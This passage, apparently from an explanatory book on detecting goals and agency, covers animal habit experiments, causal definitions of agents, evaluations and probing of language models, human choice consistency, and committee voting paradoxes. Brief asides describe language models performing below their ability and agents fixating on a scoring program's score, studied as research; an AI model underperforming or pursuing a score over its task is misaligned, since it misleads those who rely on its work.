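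Both groups had felt ill after eating a food they knew from the experiment, so illness or a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. The final test also had to be unrewarded. If pressing had still produced pellets, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing now brought something nasty, and even a rat acting purely from habit would gradually have pressed less. Without pellets, a rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing produces these pellets and that they are nasty.

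Later experiments follow much the same plan. In *Inhibition of vascular adhesion protein 1 protects dopamine neurons*, rats that had learned to press a lever for sucrose solution could drink it freely for 30 minutes a day on three days. Each day, half received lithium chloride and the other half harmless salt water. Over the next two days, each rat had two ten-minute tests with the lever but no sucrose.

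Long training can make the effect disappear. Adams (1982) found that devaluation reduced pressing in rats that had made 100 rewarded presses, but not in rats that had made 500. For the rats with more training, pressing had begun as a way to get food but had become a habit.

When pressing doesn't fall, the investigator has to check that the rats really had developed an aversion to the food. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned to press a different lever depending on a signal. In the unrewarded test, rats with an aversion to the sucrose pellets still favoured the correct lever and pressed about as much as rats without one. When pressing produced pellets again, they pressed less than the others, which showed that their aversion was real but had not affected their pressing until then. Their accuracy in the unrewarded test also shows that choosing the right action for each signal doesn't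 prove that an animal has a goal.

A habit can look like a preference. In *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting*, rats choosing between cocaine and the sweetener saccharin chose cocaine only about 27 per cent of the time. After the experimenters paired saccharin with illness, the rats' intake of it fell from 26.9 to 4.3 millilitres, but they still pressed the saccharin lever more than the cocaine lever when neither produced anything. An investigator who had recorded only their lever choices would have concluded that they still preferred saccharin.

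Habits and goals can also coexist in one animal. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* describes rats that, after exposure to amphetamine, kept pressing a lever for food they had developed an aversion to. Yet in the same test, rats with the aversion visited the food tray only 39 per cent as often as before, compared with 109 per cent for rats without it, and the drug made no difference to these visits. The result of a devaluation test therefore applies to one action at one stage of training, not to the whole animal.

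### Breaking the link between act and reward

Another test leaves the food as attractive as ever but makes the action pointless. Suppose a pellet arrives with probability 0.05 in any second when a rat presses the lever, and never arrives otherwise. The experimenter then starts delivering pellets with the same probability in seconds without a press, so pressing no longer affects how much food the rat gets. A rat that presses in order to get pellets should press less. A rat whose habit grows stronger whenever food follows a press should carry on, because food still follows presses as often as before.

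Hammond (1980) found that thirsty rats working for water pressed less once the water no longer depended on pressing. Long training also tends to make rats less sensitive to this change. But rats might press less just because free food fills them up or keeps them busy at the tray. Experimenters can control for this by training rats to perform two actions that each earn a different food, then giving away only one of the foods. If the rat is acting on what it knows, the action that earned the free food should decline more than the other.

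In *The Intentionality of Animal Action*, Heyes and Dickinson (1990) use the two tests as criteria for calling an action intentional. The *belief criterion* is that the animal acts because it has learned that the action produces the outcome, so it should act less often when the action stops producing the outcome. The *desire criterion* is that the animal acts because it wants the outcome, so it should act less often when the outcome loses its value.

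Some behaviour probably meets only the desire criterion. Hershberger (1986) put chicks in a runway where a food bowl moved away twice as fast as they approached it and came towards them twice as fast as they retreated. The chicks could reach the food only by running away from it, but they kept running after it. Chicks that no longer wanted the food would presumably have stopped, so the chase depended on the food's value but not on what chasing achieved. The rats' visits to the food tray might be similar, since an animal may be drawn to a place where food appears without having learned that going there gets it food.

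Meeting both criteria is good evidence of a goal under the predictive standard, because "it wants the pellets" correctly predicts what happens after two very different changes. It is less conclusive under the representational standard, because a look-up table like Block's could pass if somebody had filled in rows for spoiled food and free food. The investigator can reduce this risk by choosing changes the system is unlikely to have met before.

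### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give a general definition of an agent that is close to the belief criterion. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

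The rock is why they look beyond a system's actual behaviour. They object that Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices considers only that behaviour, so it might count the rock as an agent. They add that the comparison can't work for a system that makes a single choice between two options, because the description of that choice is already as short as possible and a goal can't shorten it.

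In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and makes a single choice to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it tries to go right, and 0.30 if it tries to go left.

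The experimenter now changes the ice, the cheese or both, and gives the mouse many runs in which to learn about the change.

| Ends up where it meant to go | Cheese on the right | Chance of cheese if it tries right | Chance if it tries left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 75% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 25% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 25% | 10% | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

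A mouse that wants the cheese should switch to the left after either change alone, and go right again after both. A mouse that always goes right fails as soon as one thing changes, and one that reverses direction after any change fails when both things change. In the third row, the mouse faces much the same problem as the chicks in the runway, since it has to head away from the cheese to get it.

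The mouse must be able to find out about the change. If the experimenter moves the cheese on one run without warning, a cheese-seeking mouse will go the wrong way, which shows only that it had a false belief. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish changes to how things generally work, which a system can learn about, from changes to a single event.

Their method also shows whether a system wants something for its own sake. The mouse adapts to changes in the ice, so where it ends up evidently matters to it. To test whether its position matters only because of the cheese, the experimenter makes the cheese independent of position, for example by handing it out at random wherever the mouse stands. If the mouse stops adapting to the ice, its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. A MEG score can't distinguish a means from an end, because a system scores at least as high for the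 means as for the end. The same method could help with the agents that studied a scoring program for days. If they learned that a high score no longer depended on the scoring program, agents that only wanted the score should lose interest in the program.

### The thermostat and its designer

Suppose somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room. When the room falls below 20 degrees, the thermostat switches the heater on, the room gets colder, and the thermostat keeps it on. The thermostat doesn't adapt to the change, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. But if its designers had known what the heater would do, they would have built a different thermostat. The thermostat together with the process that created it therefore adapts, so the combination counts as an agent.

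They apply the same reasoning to programs that learn by reinforcement. Training the program in a different environment would produce a different policy, so the training process is an agent. Once training has ended and the policy is fixed, the program usually keeps doing what it learned even if its actions start to have different effects, so by itself it usually isn't an agent.

The thermostat was a borderline case when we asked whether its goal describes it more briefly than its rule. Kenton and colleagues' definition gives a clear answer by locating the ability to adapt in the designers. The thermostat need not share their goal, because almost any tool counts as part of an agent if we include its maker. A carpenter, for example, would also make a different hammer for different nails. If a system adapts only together with its maker, it is safer to attribute the goal to the maker and call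 the system a means of achieving it.

A language model falls somewhere between the mouse and the thermostat. Its internal numbers normally stay fixed after training, but its output depends on its input, which can include information about a change. If the input includes a statement that the command "up" now moves a marker down, or several examples of this happening, the model may adapt without further training.

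### What the causal test requires

Kenton and colleagues prove, under strong assumptions, that their procedure correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system. The experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any way, and to change one such dependence while holding the others fixed. The system must learn about every change and always respond optimally. If several policies are equally good, it must choose among them in a fixed order, so that it doesn't switch between them without a reason. For exact results, the experimenter would also have to observe infinitely many rounds of each version.

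This is feasible for a simulated mouse, and roughly feasible for a real one. An investigator studying a three-party cabinet would have to change how tax cuts affect votes, tell the ministers, and keep everything else the same. Weaker versions of the test are still useful. A cabinet that drops its tax cuts after learning that voters dislike them has adapted in the right direction, even if nobody can test every possible electorate.

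The results also depend on which variables the investigator lists. If the list for the mouse includes its position but not the cheese, the investigator will conclude that the mouse wants to be in a certain position. Some learning programs have an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which forecasts the reward from each one. With a detailed list, the procedure finds two agents, one that follows the forecasts and one that tries to make them accurate. With a less detailed list, it finds one agent that pursues reward. Both descriptions may be right, but investigators have to say which one they are testing.

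The procedure can also miscount agents that share a goal. Kenton and colleagues describe a robot that wants whatever a person wants, and the procedure counts the two as one agent. An investigator would face the same problem when testing a cabinet whose ministers all wanted the same result. MacDermott and colleagues add that the procedure gives only a yes or no answer, whereas a mouse may adapt slowly or only partly.

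### Lack of ability and lack of a goal

A mouse that doesn't adapt to the ice may not want the cheese, or it may be unable to learn how the ice works. To separate these explanations, an investigator has to know what the system can do. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* takes ability into account by scoring models on a scale from 0 for random performance to 1 for full use of their abilities. In March and April 2025, the researchers, from Google DeepMind and elsewhere, queried eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have long since replaced these, so the method is now more informative than the scores.

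In the simplest of the four main tasks, a model has three, four or five imaginary blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and must build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure each block any number of times, but the readings are noisy. For a block of 8 centimetres, a typical reading is off by about 0.8 centimetres, and the average of four readings by about 0.4. To build a tall tower, a model should therefore measure the promising blocks several times.

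To work out what a model could achieve, the researchers first asked it only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks that look tallest. For the baseline, they simulated stacking two blocks at random.

In another task, the researchers gave the model the heights and asked for two towers as equal in height as possible. In a third, the model also had to build the towers, while the researchers replaced 20 per cent of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of this with measuring.

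Most models did not fully use their abilities. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest, and the data don't rule out that they fully used theirs. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one attempt at the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. In an attempt at the two-block tower, the same model measured the two tallest blocks four times each and the others once, and built the best possible tower.

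Longer text can't be the whole reason the models did worse on the larger tasks. When the researchers led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time within a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to organise the steps themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed well below its ability.

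The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar when the researchers counted how many measurements a model took of a single block, and broadly similar when a tower kept falling and the model had to decide whether to rebuild it. This suggests a fairly stable property, although every task involved stacking blocks.

A low score doesn't mean that a model has no goal, because it may be pursuing a different one. The researchers point out that developers may have trained these models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which competes with careful measurement. A person with several goals may also use less than their full ability on one of them, for example by measuring a shelf only once because dinner is getting cold.

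### What familiar settings can say about new ones

Even when ability isn't in doubt, behaviour in familiar settings may not be enough to predict behaviour in new ones. For the medical program described earlier, two sets of beliefs fitted everything it had done but implied opposite choices once a second drug fixed the patients' blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues also show when an observer can rule out a choice.

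In their example, 40 per cent of patients naturally have the blood pressure that the second drug produces. With the first treatment, 20 per cent of all patients both have this blood pressure and recover. With the second treatment, 40 per cent do. Nobody has seen what happens to the other 60 per cent at this blood pressure, so the program could believe that none of them would recover, or that all of them would. It could therefore put the first treatment's success rate under the drug anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent, and the second's anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent. Because these ranges overlap, the observer can't predict which treatment the program will choose.

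Now suppose that 90 per cent of patients have this blood pressure naturally, and that the share of all patients who have it and recover is 20 per cent with the first treatment and 70 per cent with the second. The ranges are then 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.8. The program will choose the second treatment whatever it believes about the remaining tenth. In a simple case like this one, the theorem means that an observer can rule out a choice if and only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some other choice.

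So an observer can predict what a system will do after a change if the new conditions were already common before the change. Even this is a best case, because the theorem assumes a lot about the observer and the system. With a real system, the investigator has to test it in the new setting or find out what it believes about that setting.

### Reading a model's internal states

Arghal and colleagues looked for such beliefs in GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through their grids. They generated 300, ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes, and ran the model ten times on each. About 97 per cent of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. All its moves were optimal on grids without walls, but only 67 per cent were optimal in the densest mazes.

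As described earlier, turning or reflecting the grids made no significant difference, but a useless key distracted the model. In another version, two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent on the same grids without the key.

They then looked inside the model. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations* in a series of layers. To find out what information these numbers contain, researchers train a *probe*, a small separate program, to predict some fact from them. Here, the probe took activations from just before the model began its written reasoning, together with the coordinates of a square, and predicted whether that square held a wall, open floor, the goal or the model's own marker. The predictions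 for every square together formed a map.

The maps were blurred but not random. The better probe labelled about 70 per cent of squares correctly, and up to 76 per cent on 11 by 11 grids. It marked several squares around the goal as the goal, but its best guess was on average less than two squares away, even on the largest grids. It was poor at locating walls. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted activations, labelled 39 per cent of squares correctly on the 11 by 11 grids, so the model doesn't store the map in a form that is easy to read.

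Arghal and colleagues used these maps to test whether the model's mistakes made sense given what it "believed". Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58 per cent were optimal on the decoded map. A mouse that runs to where it wrongly thinks the cheese is still wants the cheese, and many of the model's errors might be of this kind. But on average the real grid explained the model's moves slightly better, with 87 per cent of moves optimal on the real grid and 83 per cent on the decoded maps. There are only four possible moves, and often two of them are optimal, so a wrong move will sometimes be optimal on an inaccurate map by chance. The 58 per cent would be easier to interpret if we knew the figure for maps with the goal misplaced at random.

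Another probe tried to predict the model's next ten moves. It output all ten at once, so it couldn't base later moves on its own earlier guesses. It predicted the first move correctly 66 per cent of the time from activations recorded after the model's written reasoning, compared with 42 per cent from activations recorded before. The earlier activations were better for longer plans. From these, the probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. The accuracy of the decoded maps also fell after the reasoning, from 75 to 60 per cent. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model from a broad picture of the grid to the next step.

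The comparison with random guessing overstates how impressive the plans are. Paths through a grid often continue in one direction, so a guesser that repeated its first move would also be right much more often than one time in a thousand. Still, larger probes did not consistently outperform smaller ones, which is some evidence that the probes were reading information from the model rather than solving the maze themselves.

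### Why decoding doesn't prove use

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain certain information, but not that the model uses it to choose its moves. Similarly, a visitor could read an economic forecast in a government's files even if no minister had ever looked at it. In a language model, a probe might pick up a trace of the input that plays no part in the output. A powerful probe might also calculate the answer itself from information that the model never combined.

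*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent can observe its environment completely and handle a wide enough range of tasks, its policy must encode a model of its world. The result doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

To test whether a system uses an internal state, researchers alter that state and see whether the behaviour changes as expected. The best-known example is a language model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Li and colleagues (2023) trained probes to read the board position from the model's activations. They then changed the activations so that the probes reported a disc of the other colour on a certain square, without changing the list of moves. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, which showed that it used its internal representation of the board to predict legal moves.

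Arghal and colleagues ran a similar test on pairs of grids that differed only in where the goal or the model's marker was, chosen so that no move was optimal in both. They copied activations from one grid into the model's run on the other. Copying a single layer didn't change the chosen move in any of 456 attempts. Copying all the layers did change it, and did no damage in 144 control runs where the right move was the same on both grids. But copying all the layers replaces everything the model has computed from the words that describe the grid. That is almost the same as showing it the other grid, so the result reveals little about where the model stores the goal. The experiment doesn't establish that the maps and plans guide the model's moves, though they may well do so.

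The Othello result also concerns a belief about the board, not a goal. To show that an internal state is a goal, researchers would have to alter the state that represents the goal square without changing the rest of the map. The model should then head for the new square from any starting point, going around walls to reach it, while a probe still finds the walls and the model's marker in the same places as before.

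## People as the reference case

Ordinary adults are the clearest examples of agents we have, so if most of them fail a test of agency, the test is wrong. A test is also wrong if something that chooses at random usually passes it. Experiments on people therefore help us decide how strict a test should be.

### Adults and children against random choosers

Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007), in *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*, gave 93 students and staff at Berkeley 50 budgets each. Each budget was a line, and the participant clicked a point on it to divide tokens between two accounts. A computer then picked one account at random, and only the tokens in that account counted. The slope of the line set how many tokens the participant gave up in one account to get one more in the other, like a price. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*,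 ran nearly the same experiment online with 1,182 Dutch adults and 25 budgets.

In *GARP for Kids*, by Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001), children and undergraduates circled their favourite bundle of crisps and juice on each of 11 lists, knowing they would receive one of the bundles they circled. All three experiments compared the participants with simulated choosers that picked at random from the same kinds of budgets.

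| Participants | Budgets | Average efficiency index | Random choosers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 Berkeley students and staff | 50 | 0.954 | 0.60 |
| 1,182 Dutch adults | 25 | 0.881 | 0.66 |
| 31 children aged about 7 | 11 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| 42 children aged about 11 | 11 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| 55 undergraduates | 11 | 0.94 | 0.65 |

Exact consistency with GARP is too strict a standard. Choi, Kariv and colleagues report in their appendix that only 23 per cent of the Dutch adults had no violations. Few people passed in the 50-budget data that Aguiar and Kashaev use, but the average index was still 0.870. None of the random choosers simulated for the Berkeley and Dutch experiments passed, so passing on these budgets is strong evidence of coherence, while failing is weak evidence against it.

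A lower threshold works better. More than half of the Dutch adults scored above 0.925, compared with about 5 per cent of the random choosers, so participants were at least ten times as likely to score that high. Low scores are harder to interpret. A tenth of the Dutch adults scored 0.676 or less, which is close to the average for random choosers. These people obviously have goals, but some of them may have misunderstood the graph or clicked through it quickly.

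The 7-year-olds scored higher than the Dutch adults because they had an easier test, with fewer budgets and only three to seven bundles on each list. On that test, only 26 per cent of the 7-year-olds had no violations, compared with 62 per cent of the 11-year-olds and 65 per cent of the undergraduates. The 7-year-olds still did better than random choosers, averaging 4.3 violations compared with almost 9.

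A high score can also come from a foolish rule. According to Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 29 of the Dutch adults put all their points into the same account almost every time. Anyone who always does so gets a perfect score, because the choices fit the goal of having as many points as possible in that account. But both accounts were equally likely to pay, so whenever the favoured account was the more expensive one, choosing the other would have given the same chance of a larger prize. To detect this, the researchers added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the two accounts swapped, and recalculated the score. The average fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

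### Education, wealth and retesting

In the Dutch experiment, the average index rose from 0.863 for people with the least education to 0.899 for those with the most. It was 0.920 for people under 35 and 0.843 for those aged 65 or over. These gaps are small compared with the differences within each group.

The score also predicted wealth. In the main analysis of 517 households, Choi, Kariv and colleagues found that when the person in charge of the finances scored one standard deviation higher (about 0.14), the household had about 18 per cent more wealth, after controlling for income, education, occupation and family. Adding past income barely changed the result. They conclude that the score reflects an ability to make good decisions in many areas of life. The correlation fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, since wealth might also give people more practice with financial choices.

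If the score measures a lasting ability, people should get similar scores when they take the test again. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, checked this with new and published data on more than 1,600 people. They used a reliability coefficient that compares lasting differences between people with the total variation in scores. By the usual standards, a value below 0.5 is poor and one from 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate. In their larger new experiment, 148 people took the test twice, each time making 40 decisions in each of three formats about sharing money with their best friend. The coefficients for the efficiency index were between 0.43 and 0.52. For the older experiments, the researchers compared one half of each experiment with the other and got 0.26 for the Berkeley data and 0.50 for the Dutch data.

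Reliability is low when lasting differences between people are small relative to chance variation, so a low value doesn't mean that people choose at random. Suppose lasting differences contribute 4 units of variance to the scores and chance variation contributes another 4. The coefficient is then 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5. With 12 units of lasting differences and the same chance variation, it would be 12/(12 + 4) = 0.75. Nitsch and colleagues attribute the low values mainly to small differences between people. The index can therefore show that adults as a group are far more coherent than random choosers, yet be poor at showing which of two adults is more coherent. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021) adds that a person with less stable preferences can get the higher score.

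Coherence in one setting may also be a poor guide to coherence in another. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined two years of supermarket purchases by 1,055 shoppers and gave the same people 22 budgets in an experiment. How consistently they bought meat and vegetables was uncorrelated with how consistently they chose in the experiment. Another 302 shoppers made choices about risk, sharing and food in a single experiment, and their consistency scores were moderately correlated across the three. Seasons, discounts and the time of day affected consistency in the supermarket, so some apparent inconsistencies there may be changes in what people wanted. An investigator shouldn't expect a person, or any other system, to be equally coherent in every setting.

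### When the answer depends on the question

Some inconsistencies are too regular to be due to chance. In *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between a safe bet and a long shot, and to put a price on each. Many people chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants priced the long shot higher every time they chose the safe bet.

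The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the effect came from weak incentives or some other flaw in the method, and they tried to remove it in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). One of their safe bets won $4 with probability 35/36 and otherwise lost $1. The matching long shot won $16 with probability 11/36 and otherwise lost $1.50. On average the two bets pay almost the same, $3.86 and $3.85. When the bets were hypothetical, people who chose the safe bet still put a higher price on the long shot 56 per cent of the time. With real money at stake, they did so 70 per cent of the time. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, was much rarer. If the reversals were careless mistakes, real money should have made them less common, and they would not have gone so heavily in one direction.

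These reversals make a money pump possible. Suppose a woman prices the long shot at $5.50 and the safe bet at $3.75, but prefers the safe bet when she has to choose between them. A dealer can sell her the long shot for $5.50, swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for $3.75. She has lost $1.75 and owns neither bet.

The wording of a question can have a similar effect. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the results were described as lives saved, 72 per cent of one group preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone, but only 22 per cent of another group chose the certain option when the same results were described as deaths. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the people would have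 answered differently with the other wording.

Choices also change as an outcome gets closer. In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Read and van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack for the following week, then let them choose again when the snack was due. The workers chose unhealthy snacks much more often when they would get them immediately.

### Slips, conflicts and constructed preferences

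Choi, Kariv and colleagues list several reasons why choices might violate GARP. People may miscalculate or click in the wrong place, use a simple rule to avoid a difficult calculation, or judge each option against a reference point that moves. Only the first is clearly a slip. Someone who meant to choose 40 tokens but clicked on 45 already had a preference, and will usually correct the mistake if given the chance. Slips should go in different directions and become rarer when people have more time or a clearer display.

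The office workers' snacks are a different case. A man who chooses fruit for next Tuesday but switches to chocolate when Tuesday comes may do the same every week, so we can predict both choices. He seems to have two conflicting preferences, one for the future and one for the present. If he asks a colleague to lock the chocolate away, that is some evidence of which one he would rather follow.

Preference reversals and framing effects suggest a more radical view, that people often have no settled ranking until someone asks for one. On this *constructed-preference* view, which Slovic set out in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the form of the question affects how people work out their answer. A question about price draws attention to the $16 prize, while a choice between bets draws attention to the chance of winning. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*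 (1990) that most reversals arose because people overpriced the long shot, and few came from cycles in their choices. This result also fits the milder view that people do rank the bets but are bad at translating their ranking into dollars. Framing is harder to explain that way, because both groups answered the same kind of question.

Not every preference can be constructed in this way. Nobody has to work out whether they prefer $5 to $4. In the experiment with social security numbers described earlier, from *"Coherent Arbitrariness"* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found that nearly everyone offered more for the better of two wines, even though the prices they offered depended partly on the digits. An investigator can ask the same question in several forms, and the parts of the answer that stay the same are the best evidence of what the person wanted beforehand.

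### Habits are hard to produce in the laboratory

Outcome devaluation, described above for rats, tests for goals without requiring a complete ranking. In *A Specific Role for Posterior Dorsolateral Striatum in Human Habit Learning* (2009), Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty trained people to press buttons for snacks, then let them eat one snack until they were tired of it. After one day of training, people pressed less for that snack, but after three days they pressed about as much for it as for the other one. This suggests that long practice had produced a habit, as it does in rats.

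*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to reproduce this effect by training people for longer. Two used a task in which people avoided something unpleasant, one used rewards, and two repeated the 2009 experiment. Extra training did not make people less sensitive to the change in value in any of them. Pool and colleagues (2022) later tried again across four laboratories and also found no overall effect of training. These failures are some evidence that people in such experiments keep track of what their actions are for. They don't show that people have no habits, because a few days of pressing buttons may be too little practice, and a strange task probably makes people pay attention.

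Hardwick and colleagues (2019) succeeded in exposing a habit by limiting the time people had to respond. In *Time-Dependent Competition Between Goal-Directed and Habitual Response Preparation*, participants practised pressing a key for each symbol, and the researchers then changed the correct key for some symbols. When people who had practised for days had to respond very quickly, they often pressed the old key. With slightly more time, they pressed the right one. The habit was present in both cases, but people could override it if they had time to think.

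People also act from habit in familiar places. In *The Pull of the Past* (2011), Neal and colleagues gave people fresh or stale popcorn. In a cinema, people who usually ate popcorn there ate as much stale popcorn as fresh, although they disliked the stale popcorn. They ate less of it when they watched music videos in a meeting room, or when they had to use their other hand in the cinema. An investigator who tested them only in the cinema with their usual hand would have missed how well they could adjust.

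### Do people correct their inconsistencies?

We can recognise a neighbour as an agent without an efficiency index. If we know that she wants to catch the 8.10 train, we can predict when she will leave the house, and we expect her to take the bus if the line closes. People also often seem to treat an inconsistency as something to correct once they notice it, though the evidence on this is mixed. Such a tendency would be good evidence that they are trying to follow a ranking, since we would not expect a program that merely produces consistent choices to repair a fault.

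Letting people reconsider their choices doesn't reliably reduce violations. Harbaugh and colleagues gave their participants a second chance to consider every list, without pointing out any violations. The 7-year-olds changed two choices on average, and those who changed more ended up with fewer violations than their first answers would have predicted. Among the 11-year-olds and undergraduates, changes didn't reduce violations. The researchers suspect that the older participants who changed their minds had no strong preference between the bundles. Nitsch and colleagues also let people revise earlier choices, and the results supported their view that mistakes were not the main reason for the low reliability of the scores.

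People are more likely to correct inconsistent choices when the inconsistency loses them money or when they see the conflict. Chu and Chu (1990) ran the money pump on people whose prices and choices disagreed, and a few rounds removed most of the reversals. This might show only that people learn to avoid a particular loss. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, therefore asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow, including transitivity and independence. The participants then chose between lotteries. If their choices broke a rule they had accepted, the researchers showed them the conflict and let them change the choices, give up the rule or leave both as they were. Many people had accepted the rules, and many then changed their choices to fit.

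Other people see the conflict and stand by their choices. The economist Maurice Allais devised a well-known example. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. The independence axiom rules out this combination, because the second choice only removes an 89 per cent chance of $1 million from both options in the first. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Slovic and Tversky gave people written arguments for and against following the axiom here, and most of those who had violated it did so again. They may have been stubborn, or they may have cared about certainty in a way that the axiom doesn't allow.

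Something can therefore be an agent without correcting every inconsistency that somebody points out. People may also correct their choices because they want to look consistent. Harbaugh and colleagues first tried their test on economics lecturers and graduate students, who said afterwards that they had mainly wanted to avoid embarrassing violations. Most of them took all crisps or all juice, because they knew this would pass the test. An investigator can find out whether a correction reflects what someone wants by asking the question again later in different words, with a real reward, and seeing whether the revised choice stays the same.

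## Organisations and states

Every member of a committee can be consistent while the committee's decisions conflict. A person who notices a conflict between her own choices can change one of them, but a conflict between a committee's decisions may go unnoticed unless the rules make it someone's job to look for it. An investigator therefore has to ask whether an organisation has goals and beliefs of its own, which would make it a *group agent*, or whether only its members have them.

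People can share a goal without forming a group agent. Two people who carry a piano upstairs together share a goal, but on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, as Moen (2021) explains in *Eliminating Group Agency*, this means only that each of them intends that they do it together, not that there is a third mind with that goal. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, draws a similar contrast between group agency and the way people synchronise their intentions, which the psychologist Michael Tomasello has studied in experiments. If the two carriers work for a removal firm, and it sends two others to finish the job when they fall ill, the goal starts to look like the firm's.

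### When majorities contradict one another

In an example Moen uses, three members of a university committee must decide whether to give a junior academic a permanent post. They agree that she should get it if and only if she is a good researcher (P) and a good teacher (Q).

| | P: good researcher | Q: good teacher | P and Q: gets the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ada** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Ben** | Yes | No | No |
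| **Cleo** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. If the committee adopts every majority view, it holds that the candidate meets both requirements but should not get the post.

Legal scholars noticed that majority votes in court can contradict each other. A majority of judges may find that a contract was valid and a majority may find that the defendant broke it, while a majority also finds that he isn't liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the *discursive dilemma* and give another example. Three employees who own their company will give up a pay rise to buy a safety device if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss. Each employee doubts a different condition, so each condition has the support of two employees, but all three reject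 the sacrifice.

### Why changing the voting rule doesn't help

List and Pettit prove that no procedure for combining the members' views can do all of the following:

- accept any combination of views, provided each member's own views are complete and consistent;
- give every member equal weight;
- treat every proposition alike, so that the group's view of it depends only on how members voted on that proposition;
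- always produce a complete and consistent set of views that includes whatever follows from them.

The proof for this committee is short. Ada and Ben accept P, Ada and Cleo accept Q, and Ben and Cleo accept "not both P and Q". Each proposition has exactly two supporters, so a procedure that treats members and propositions alike must accept all three or reject all three. It can't accept them all, because they can't all be true. If it rejects them all, the committee contradicts itself by holding that the candidate is a bad researcher, a bad teacher, and good at both.

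A group can escape only by giving up one of the conditions, and each escape has a price.

| Way out | What the committee decides | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on P and Q, then accept what follows | She gets the post | Overrides the two members who oppose it |
| Vote only on the post | She doesn't get it | The committee can't say which requirement she fails |
| Let Ada, as chair, decide | She gets the post | Ignores what Ben and Cleo know |
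| Accept only what everyone accepts | Nothing | Most business stops |
| Show members the conflict and vote again | Depends on who gives way | The result may reflect bargaining |

Large groups can loosen the fourth way out. With *k* propositions, they need only require more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes to accept each one. Fewer than 1/*k* of the members then oppose any accepted proposition, so all the opponents together can't make up the whole group. At least one member therefore accepts everything the group accepts, and since that member is consistent, so is the group. Here *k* is 3 and the group has three members, so the rule still requires all three votes.

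The dilemma also disappears if a group has an odd number of members who can be lined up in a single order so that, on every question, those who say yes are on one side and those who say no are on the other. The majority view is then always the view of the member in the middle. Discussion may bring a group closer to such an order, but no rule can guarantee it.

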